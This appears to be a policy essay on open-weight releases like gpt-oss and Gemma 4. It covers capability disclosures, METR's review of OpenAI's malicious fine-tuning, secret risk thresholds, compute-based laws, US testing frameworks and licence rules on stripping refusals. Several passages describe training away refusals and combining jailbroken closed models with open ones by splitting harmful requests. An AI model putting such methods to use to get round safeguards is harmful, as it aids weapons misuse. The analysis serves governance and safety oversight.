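Google published less about dangerous capabilities for Gemma 4 than it had for Gemma 2, although the newer models are far more capable. It could have tested the five sizes to different standards and trained only the 31-billion-parameter model to be dangerous as a test, as OpenAI did with the larger gpt-oss model.

| Disclosure | gpt-oss (2025) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
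|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding against a named threshold | Below High | None | None | None |
| Biology or CBRN results | Scores on several tests | Knowledge "low", no scores | Knowledge "low", no scores | None |
| Hacking results | Scores | Scores | None | None |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Biology and cyber | None described | None described | None described |
| Outside testing or review | Yes | None described | None described | None described |

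## What outside reviewers saw, recommended and could not see

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its malicious fine-tuning: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. Their advice improved the tests. But METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI never told it what results would have led to the model being classified as High capability.

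METR published an account of its review in October 2025. SecureBio and Kang do not seem to have published their own, so most of what is known about the process comes from METR's account and OpenAI's model card.

### What the reviewers received

According to METR, OpenAI initially shared three things with the reviewers:

- an early draft of the study, with preliminary results
- a detailed description of the training data and tasks
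- transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini

The reviewers could also question the study's authors in a one-hour session.

The preliminary results came from o4-mini too. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b afterwards, in light of the reviewers' advice. o4-mini was a sensible stand-in, since the two models score about the same on standard benchmarks, and advice is most useful before the main experiment. But METR was reviewing preliminary work on a different model, so it relied on the published study and OpenAI's own explanations to find out what OpenAI had done with its recommendations.

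METR does not list the model itself among the materials. SecureBio did test the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and had also supplied some of the biology tests OpenAI used. Few organisations have this expertise, so the overlap is understandable, but SecureBio's work as test author, tester and reviewer shouldn't count as three independent checks.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this arrangement a methodology review and distinguishes it from an independent evaluation, in which outsiders apply their own methods to a model. It argues that few groups outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat the fine-tuning. That is a good reason for OpenAI to do the training itself, but it doesn't explain why only SecureBio tested the result, since testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it.

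OpenAI arranged broader outside testing for GPT-5, a closed model it released the same month as gpt-oss. Several organisations tested early versions, including some with fewer safeguards, and some of the testers could read the model's reasoning. A panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version that never refused, and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI describes no such panel for gpt-oss, although it could not withdraw that model once it was released.

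### Limits on advice and publication

OpenAI narrowly limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to be about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed advice on mitigations. METR says it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights.

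A deadline of less than three weeks favours extra training runs and clearer reporting over slow experiments, and it practically rules out a laboratory trial with novices. Companies need deadlines, but this one was more suitable for a product launch than for a release that can't be undone.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its post. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. METR had compared the published study with the earlier draft when discussing how OpenAI responded to a request for clear thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. The deleted passage may have been harmless, but it concerned the most contested part of the review, and readers can't find out what changed between the two versions.

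These terms seem to be normal for OpenAI. The company has published sample contract clauses that require assessors to get written approval before they publish and treat their work as confidential. One clause lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the findings. It says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's post criticises OpenAI quite directly, so the company evidently did not use its right of approval to block all criticism.

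### What OpenAI changed

Most of the important changes concerned debugging laboratory protocols, the skill gpt-oss was worst at. OpenAI added training data in which o3 had planted errors, and a second test, TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols were not online. Without these additions, the study would have had much less evidence on this skill.

According to METR, OpenAI also corrected an error in ProtocolQA that had inflated scores, and reran every model. Most of the reviewers' advice was about trying harder to draw out capabilities, which could only make gpt-oss look more dangerous, but this correction lowered scores on the test that mattered most to the verdict. METR does not say by how much. The correction was presumably right, but the size of the error would show how close the original scores came to the expert baselines.

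OpenAI also updated an old virology test, tried better scaffolding on the cyber challenges, and checked its fine-tuning settings with other researchers at the company. It specified how it had calculated the expert baselines, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability.

### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

The published counts do not agree:

| Whose recommendations, and who counted | Submitted | Adopted | High urgency | High urgency adopted |
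|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, according to OpenAI | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR's, as METR says OpenAI reported | 17 | 9 | Not given | Not given |
| METR's, adding up METR's own table | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

OpenAI and METR must have counted the recommendations differently, perhaps by splitting or merging some items. If METR submitted 17 of the 22, SecureBio and Kang submitted the other five. But if METR marked six of the 12 urgent ones, SecureBio and Kang must have marked the other six, one more than they submitted. OpenAI's appendix also lists ten adopted recommendations instead of 11.

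METR attributes the figure of nine to the model card, but the card gives no separate count for METR. It uses nine only for the total number of urgent recommendations that OpenAI adopted from all the reviewers. METR may have misread this, or OpenAI may have privately given METR another figure.

The difference between the nine and the eight may also reflect a real disagreement. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI lists this as implemented, writing that it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR counts it as only partially addressed because OpenAI still had not published clear criteria.

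On any of these counts, OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations and most of the urgent ones. By METR's tally, it adopted five of seven recommendations about drawing out the model's capabilities, but only two of six about additional tests and one of three requests for other information. The advice therefore had more influence on how thoroughly OpenAI drew out those capabilities than on what it measured or disclosed.

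### The urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI gives reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

1. **Use best-of-N scaffolding in all the tests.** With this technique, a model produces several answers or actions and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried it in some experiments and expected little from more.
2. **Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds.** OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap, and said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
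3. **Measure what an attacker could do with open and closed models together.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the mostly harmless questions in its tests, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

The first decision seems fine, because extra methods of this kind had barely helped in the cyber experiments. The second is also defensible, since dropping ProtocolQA would have removed one of the few tests that gpt-oss failed.

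The third is the weakest. A sensible attacker would combine models, though OpenAI is probably right that its tests could not measure this well. The attacker could ask the best hosted model every question that looks innocent, and use gpt-oss only for those the hosted model refuses. gpt-oss could then be more useful to them than its scores suggest.

Wallace and colleagues partly cover the case of an attacker who combines gpt-oss with a closed model. They treat a version of o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. However, OpenAI already treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, and an attacker who got past some of its safeguards would have had a stronger model than o3 to use with gpt-oss.

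METR says OpenAI at least partially addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations, so the three that OpenAI declined probably came from SecureBio or Kang. If so, OpenAI declined about half of the urgent recommendations those two made. Neither has published an account, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's reasons satisfied them.

### The undisclosed thresholds

METR's central concern was how OpenAI decides that a model is High in biology. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts on three of four tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the verdict on a similar model seemed to depend heavily on that test. METR asked which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and why ProtocolQA was one of the tests.

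OpenAI replied to the second part that ProtocolQA measured an ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure. On the first part, it said that it decides through "a holistic process" and not by test results alone.

METR raised the issue again after OpenAI published the study. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure it used to register them.

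In science, pre-registration means recording in advance what result will count as a success, so that researchers can't change the criterion after seeing the data. A private record can still keep OpenAI's staff from fooling themselves, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the record exists, that it predates the results and that the company followed it.

The choice of rule matters a great deal here. The table applies four invented rules to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, using its results on OpenAI's five main biology tests and, for tacit knowledge, the lower of the two expert baselines:

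| Invented rule for High in biology | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Beats the experts on at least one test | High |
| Beats the experts on most tests | High |
| Beats the experts on a protocol-debugging test | Below High |
| Beats the experts on every test | Below High |

So the same scores support either verdict. OpenAI's actual rule is probably closer to the last two, because OpenAI calls ProtocolQA "a required component of the assessment". That phrase could mean that a model must pass ProtocolQA to be rated High, or only that OpenAI must run the test.

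OpenAI published one relevant number, the expert baseline of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which it describes as an "indicative threshold". OpenAI lists this test among the changes that followed the reviewers' advice, so it probably set the threshold late in the process, though possibly before it scored gpt-oss. METR acknowledges that new benchmarks make pre-registration difficult, and suggests that developers show updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

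### Whether holistic judgement is a good reason for secrecy

OpenAI has a reasonable case for relying on judgement rather than a fixed rule. Applying such a rule to the faulty version of ProtocolQA could have given the wrong answer. Judgement can also make the company more cautious, as when it treats a model as High because it cannot rule out that the model has reached that level.

But OpenAI could use judgement and still publish its thresholds. It could state in advance which results would normally lead it to rate a model High, and then explain any exception. A number like 36.4% seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. To limit the risk that developers train their models towards a published target, OpenAI could disclose the required score and keep the questions private.

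OpenAI's published definition does not fill the gap. Gupta and colleagues rated several parts of OpenAI's CBRN criteria as only partly explicit. For example, the criteria mention "step-by-step" help but set no standard for how good that help must be.

Even a public threshold could be set in the wrong place. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the company's tests of its earlier model o1-preview, looks for tests that are clearly easier than helping a novice and that the model clearly fails. That is a good standard for a below-threshold finding. The gpt-oss assessment does not clearly meet it, because a model that debugs worse than a PhD scientist could still help a novice.

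METR says OpenAI asked it to assess whether the justifications for the thresholds were clear, not whether they were valid. Its review is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI made a serious attempt to draw out the model's capabilities, but not independent evidence that the thresholds were in the right place or were set in advance.

Peer review at ICLR 2026 could not settle this either. Wallace and colleagues explicitly leave the final decision about risk to OpenAI's internal process, so a referee could approve of the whole study and still not know what the High threshold requires.

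### Reviews that judge the conclusion

METR has gone further with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR saw non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. That review also depended on the developer's cooperation, but METR could say whether the evidence was good enough, which was outside its remit for gpt-oss.

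*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes something similar for research papers. In its hypothetical example, a developer claims that a model stays below a critical level on 2,400 CBRN prompts. A panel decides whether the evidence supports the claim within a stated scope and publishes the gaps it finds. The developer must also list what it did not measure, such as its automated grader's error rate. For gpt-oss, a panel like this could have checked the thresholds and their dates without making them public.

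For Gemma, Google has published no outside review comparable even to the limited one of gpt-oss. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. In its Gemma 4 technical report, Google DeepMind (2026) promises to share models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, but names no outsider who checked that judgement.

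Outside testing is feasible for smaller developers too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security firm, tested the Beam model on private hacking challenges. Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts on average, depending on the type of task, but completed none of the full attack scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially change the cyber threat. For a model with open weights, that qualification would be the main weakness, because an attacker can retrain the model.

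## What laws and governments require before weights are released

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google had to approve the release of gpt-oss or Gemma 4, and probably no law required the companies to test these models for dangerous capabilities. The two most relevant laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply most of their safety requirements only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and both releases seem to fall below their thresholds. When the US government set up pre-release testing in 2026, it left out open-weight models.

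### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. At the first level, every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights public.

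The second level covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs here if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations), and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The provider then has to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against cyberattacks and theft.

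These duties would have required something like OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, but the developer would still have done the testing and decided whether to release the model. The Act doesn't require a licence before release. The European Commission can itself evaluate a model and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but a recall would do little about weights people have already downloaded.

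The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It does not seem to have done this for gpt-oss or Gemma. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, but under the Act the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Google also released Gemma 4 during that year.

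### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It has no exemption for open weights. If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a new model above the threshold, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

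California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in its Frontier Governance Framework, so the law has probably influenced what the company writes down. But SB 53 mostly turns existing practice into a legal duty. Developers still choose their own thresholds and tests, and California can fine a company for breaking its published rules but can't block a release.

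### How much computing gpt-oss and Gemma took

OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but in practice much of that capacity goes unused. Assuming 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total is:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

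This is about 30% of the EU's line and 3% of California's. Even at 100% utilisation, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24, still below both lines. However, the 2.1 million hours may not include all of the training. OpenAI gives the figure in its description of pre-training, and the reinforcement learning that followed may have been extra. At 40% utilisation, this later training would have needed more than twice as much computing as the reported run to bring the model to the EU's line.

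Another common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed about 325 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. OpenAI says only that it used "trillions". The first estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

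The same method gives a rough figure for Gemma 4 31B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for Gemma 4 31B, training took about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Reaching the EU's threshold would have required nearly four times as much data, which is possible but would be a large increase.

| Model | Estimated operations | Share of EU line | Share of California line |
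|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 × 10^23 | 3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 × 10^24 | 30% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, if trained on 14 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10^24 | 26% | 2.6% |

### What a compute line misses

Legislators had good reasons to base the trigger on the amount of computing used in training. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and it is harder to argue about than whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. The trigger also spares small companies and universities.

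But developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing. Gemma 4 31B roughly matches o3 in general science, and o3 is near OpenAI's High threshold in biology. Yet Gemma probably took about a quarter of the computing that would trigger the EU's safety duties. An open model could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold while staying well below either legal threshold for computing.

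Distillation makes this more likely, because an estimate based on the student model's size leaves out the computing used to train its teacher. Fixed compute thresholds will therefore probably miss more dangerous models as training methods improve, unless officials lower them or designate models individually.

The EU rules also mostly don't cover people who modify an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model counts as a new provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, that is roughly 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million to $2.8 million at the prices thezvi assumed. The biology start-up in METR's example could stay below that threshold and have no obligations under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

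OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss was therefore largely voluntary, and so was Google's decision to publish less about Gemma 4. A company that publishes a false statement about its testing could still be held liable under ordinary consumer or securities law, but those laws don't require it to test.

### US testing leaves open weights out

In May 2026, a month after the first Gemma 4 release, the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for such testing, in which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

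Officials presented the framework to AI companies in closed meetings on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the framework exempts open models made by US companies and asks developers to submit only closed US models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release.

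The White House did not publish the framework's text, so both reports rely on unnamed people briefed on it. They do agree on the exemption. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a *Daily Signal* report, officials told industry representatives that they were considering extending the framework to open weights. The text was still private in August, so outsiders had no good way to follow what became of that idea.

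The framework would probably not have covered models like gpt-oss and Gemma 4 even without the exemption, since neither was state of the art when released. Ramkumar's sources thought that even Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit their models. As described in the *Journal*, the trigger also depended on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify. The exemption matters more for future releases. If a US company published the weights of a model that matched the best closed ones at hacking, the government would test the closed models before release but not the open one, even though open weights can't be withdrawn once published.

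Developers of closed models have less freedom to skip the voluntary review than the word "voluntary" suggests. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later. OpenAI had delayed new models while officials finished the framework, and the government had made Anthropic withdraw two versions of its Mythos model in June. US officials can therefore overrule a lab in practice. With open weights, they would have to do so before publication, and they have no routine way under the framework to find out in time that they should.

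### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

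The companies later agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December in The Jerusalem Post. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have the board committee meet by that same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work.

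The accord creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law.

Unlike the August framework, the accord does not seem to exempt open weights. The passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) don't mention them. They call for companies to monitor the capabilities of "their models" during training and deployment, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Nvidia and Meta, which have both published open weights, are among the signatories.

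Whether the accord covers a model like Gemma depends on the definition of "frontier model", which the reported text does not give. Google's own safety framework defines the term by comparing a model with the company's other models. If Google's auditor uses that definition, Gemma 4 would probably fall outside the audit. The commitment to monitor models during deployment also makes little sense for downloaded copies.

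Even when the audit requirement covers a model, the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The auditor does not decide whether the model is below a threshold and has no power to stop a release. An audit could still have been useful for gpt-oss, because an auditor with access to internal records could check that OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds existed before the tests and that the Safety Advisory Group applied them. It would be a considerable improvement if auditors did this and published their findings, but the quoted passages do not require publication.

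Earlier White House commitments, from 2023, had a similar gap. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, and lists open-sourcing among the subjects they left out.

### The dispute over mandatory testing

Anthropic wants the government to test both open and closed models before release. The basic argument is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, so a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not its weights are open. If anything, testing before release matters more for open weights, because they can't be recalled.

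Government testers also have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) cites both in its call for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. A government laboratory could, for example, test for nuclear weapons capabilities, which OpenAI's thresholds don't cover.

Critics reply that such rules would entrench the largest companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Trump's adviser David Sacks and others warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape safety rules that keep out their competitors. A large lab can absorb a month's delay and hire compliance staff much more easily than a start-up or a university can. Companies that sell closed models also gain if open models become harder to publish. Conversely, Fortune (2026) reports that the August exemption could help companies trying to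 catch up with the leaders.

The critics are right about the incentives, but their argument works better against a badly designed rule than against testing itself. A rule could start with cheap, government-funded tests of general capability and require expensive tests only for models that do well. Very few developers would reach the second stage. The first stage would add little to the cost of training a model the size of gpt-oss-120b.

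The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption on different grounds. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. The argument holds for monitoring and account bans, but it is much less convincing for tests before release, which work equally well on both.

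Foreign competition is the harder problem. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the voluntary framework was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. A mandatory US test would not stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing weights either, and it could hold back an American open model while an equally dangerous Chinese one stayed available. But the government can download and test a Chinese company's weights without its permission, and it could at least warn hospitals, banks and software companies about what attackers now have.

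Supporters of testing disagree about what should follow from it. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker bill without these provisions. Repeated tests make sense for a hosted model because its developer can respond to a bad result. Only a test before publication can prevent an open model's release, and only if someone has the power to act on the result.

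## Licence terms: Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss

Even where the law requires little of a developer, the developer can use a licence to set the legal terms under which people may use, change and share its model's weights. Google wrote its own licence for Gemma 1 to 3, and Meta wrote its own for Llama, both with long lists of forbidden uses. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for, and Google switched to it for Gemma 4 in April 2026.

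Meta forbids people to remove Llama 4's refusals, while Apache 2.0 lets anyone remove them from gpt-oss. The difference is big on paper but matters less in practice, because licences mostly restrain companies that a developer can find and sue.

### Google's terms for Gemma 1 to 3

Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, anyone who uses, modifies or shares one of the older Gemma models accepts the terms by doing so, wherever they got their copy. They must also follow Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, dated February 2024, which Google can update.

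Most of the uses Google forbids are everyday harms, such as spam, harassment, defamation, malware and sexually explicit content. Google also rules out automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas like housing and insurance. Google does not name biological or chemical weapons, though its general ban on promoting illegal activities would cover them. The ban most relevant to open weights is on "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters".

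Anyone who shares Gemma, or a model derived from it, must include these restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the recipients, provide a copy of Google's terms and mark any files they changed. Google counts offering the model through an API as sharing it. It also counts a model as derived from Gemma if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights. The restrictions are meant to apply however many times the model is passed on, but if one person leaves them out, people who download that person's copy may never learn that they exist.

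If someone breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and they must then delete every copy in their "possession or control". Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though in practice it could do this only on a hosted service. Google pulled Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after the model falsely claimed that US senator Marsha Blackburn was involved in criminal activity, according to Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*.

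### Meta's terms for Llama

Llama 4, released in April 2025, seems to be the last Llama generation, since Meta gave its 2026 models another name. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* calls the Llama licence a "bespoke commercial license", and several of its terms are plainly commercial.

Llama's best-known licence term is the 700-million-user clause. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires a company to get separate permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. The test applies only once, so a company that grows past 700 million later keeps its rights. Meta introduced the clause with Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) described it then as a move to lock out rivals. That seems right, because the few companies with so many users are among the least likely to help someone build a weapon.

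Meta also sets naming rules. A company that builds a product on Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama". If it uses Llama or Llama's outputs to train another model and distributes that model, the new model's name must begin with "Llama". These rules promote Meta's brand, but they also make an altered model's origin easier to see if the person who altered it obeys them.

Llama's safety rules are in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. They are more specific than Google's about catastrophic harm. The policy prohibits military and nuclear uses and activities covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons. It also prohibits using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, so an electric company could not use it to help manage a city's grid. Its ban on any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" is broader than Google's wording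 about filters.

Meta also gives people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. But Europeans can still use a product that an American company built with the models, and that company can have staff in its European office work on it. The exclusion therefore does little for Europeans' safety, whatever Meta's reason for it was.

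### What Apache 2.0 allows

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify, share and sell the licensed work for any purpose without paying. People who pass it on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright notices. They can release their own changes under different terms. The copyright permission is irrevocable, so OpenAI can't withdraw it from someone whose use of gpt-oss it dislikes. The patent permission ends only if the user sues someone, claiming that the work infringes a patent.

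Google's older Gemma terms and Meta's Llama licences do not meet the standard definition of open source, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains. The definition excludes licences that discriminate against people or groups, or that forbid use in a particular field, such as genetic research. Both companies' terms forbid certain uses, and Meta's also exclude very large companies and, for some models, Europeans. Even a licence that forbids only the making of biological weapons, which is already illegal, does not meet the definition.

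OpenAI added a two-sentence usage policy to gpt-oss. The first sentence describes OpenAI's hopes for its tools, and the second contains the only obligation. In the smaller model's *USAGE POLICY*, the second sentence reads, "By using OpenAI gpt-oss-20b, you agree to comply with all applicable law."

This probably doesn't bind anyone in a useful way. OpenAI describes use under Apache 2.0 as "subject to" the policy, so someone who read it and then committed a crime with gpt-oss might have broken a promise to OpenAI as well as the law. But they already had to obey the law, and the policy doesn't give OpenAI a right to end the licence or demand deletion. Apache 2.0 also doesn't require people to pass the policy on. A Hugging Face user, Kenan023214, removed the file from a repository in *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, and people who download the model from there may never see OpenAI's sentence.

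### One altered model under three licences

Suppose a company downloads a model, fine-tunes it on its own data, removes the refusals and publishes the new weights for anyone to use. Its legal position depends on which model it started from:

| Question | Gemma 3 | Llama 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is removing the refusals a breach? | Probably | Yes | No |
| Must the company pass on rules about use? | Yes | Yes | No |
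| Which developer could sue over the removal? | Google | Meta | None |
| What must the company delete if the developer ends the licence? | Its copies of Gemma and the altered model | Its copies of Llama, including those inside the altered model | Nothing, since OpenAI cannot end it on this ground |
| What happens to copies that others have downloaded? | They remain | They remain | They remain |

A company that removed Gemma 3's refusals to make a better tool for doctors could argue that it had not broken Google's terms. Google forbids circumventing "safety filters", but the refusals in the weights are not filters in the usual sense. Google also lists the ban under "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", and the company could say that its work was none of these. Google would probably still win, because the clause also covers intentionally driving the model to break the policy, and a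 model without refusals will break it for anyone who asks.

Meta's wording is less open to dispute. A company would breach the licence as soon as it intentionally removed the model's refusals, even if nobody ever misused the result. It would also have agreed to cover Meta's losses if someone else sued Meta over the altered model. That agreement could deter a company more than the threat of Meta suing it for removing the refusals, since Meta would find it hard to show how much the removal had cost it.

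The gpt-oss licence permits what the company did. OpenAI could object to any missing licence text or notices, but not to the removal of refusals. The usage policy would matter only if the company broke a law, and removing a model's refusals is not generally a crime. The same applies to Gemma 4, because Google also released it under Apache 2.0.

Any licence is harder to enforce against people who download the altered model. Google's terms are meant to bind them too, but if the company that altered the model left the terms out, Google would have to persuade a court that these people had agreed to terms they never saw. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, because a training program sets their values, not a person. If it doesn't, Google and Meta have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who accepted it.

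Someone harmed by the altered model would not be a party to any of these agreements, so they would normally have to sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence. The choice of licence would make little difference to their case.

### How much a licence deters

Companies take these terms seriously. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, a compliance guide from the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom, sets out who may use Llama 2 and what notices they must keep. VentureBeat reports that Google's custom licence for Gemma created extra work for legal and compliance teams and pushed many companies towards other models. If licence terms can deter a company from using a model, they can presumably also deter some of its staff from doing what the licence forbids.

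But the companies deterred by Google's restrictions were mostly ordinary businesses, and according to VentureBeat they turned to models from Mistral and Alibaba, most of which were released under the Apache 2.0 licence. So the restrictions moved some careful users to models without them, which can't have prevented much harm.

The restrictions are probably most useful on hosting platforms. A site such as Hugging Face is an identifiable business, and Google or Meta can ask it to remove an altered model because the uploader broke the licence. OpenAI cannot make that argument about a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed, and would have to appeal to the site's own rules. A takedown makes the model harder to find for people who couldn't have removed the refusals themselves, although someone can upload the file again elsewhere.

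The threat of a contract claim in a California court will not deter an anonymous attacker who is willing to commit mass murder. Meta also depends on others to notice violations, and gives an email address for reporting them. It does not say in its policy or its FAQ how many reports it receives or what it has done about them, so it is hard to judge how much it enforces the rules.

The licences would also do little about METR's example of a biology start-up that publishes a retrained model. Neither Google nor Meta forbids legitimate biological research, so the start-up could make the model much better at biology without breaching either licence, as long as it kept the refusals and passed on the terms. A later user could then remove the refusals.

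Meta's ban on removing safety measures also restricts safety research. To repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning on Llama 4, an outside group would first have to train away the model's refusals, which Meta forbids. Researchers can run the same test on gpt-oss without OpenAI's permission, but for Llama 4 they would need an exception from Meta. Meta invites such requests and considers them case by case, so it decides who may run these tests on its model.

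### Meta's licences in 2026

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said that open ones would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, under Apache 2.0. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Willison (2026) welcomed the change from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

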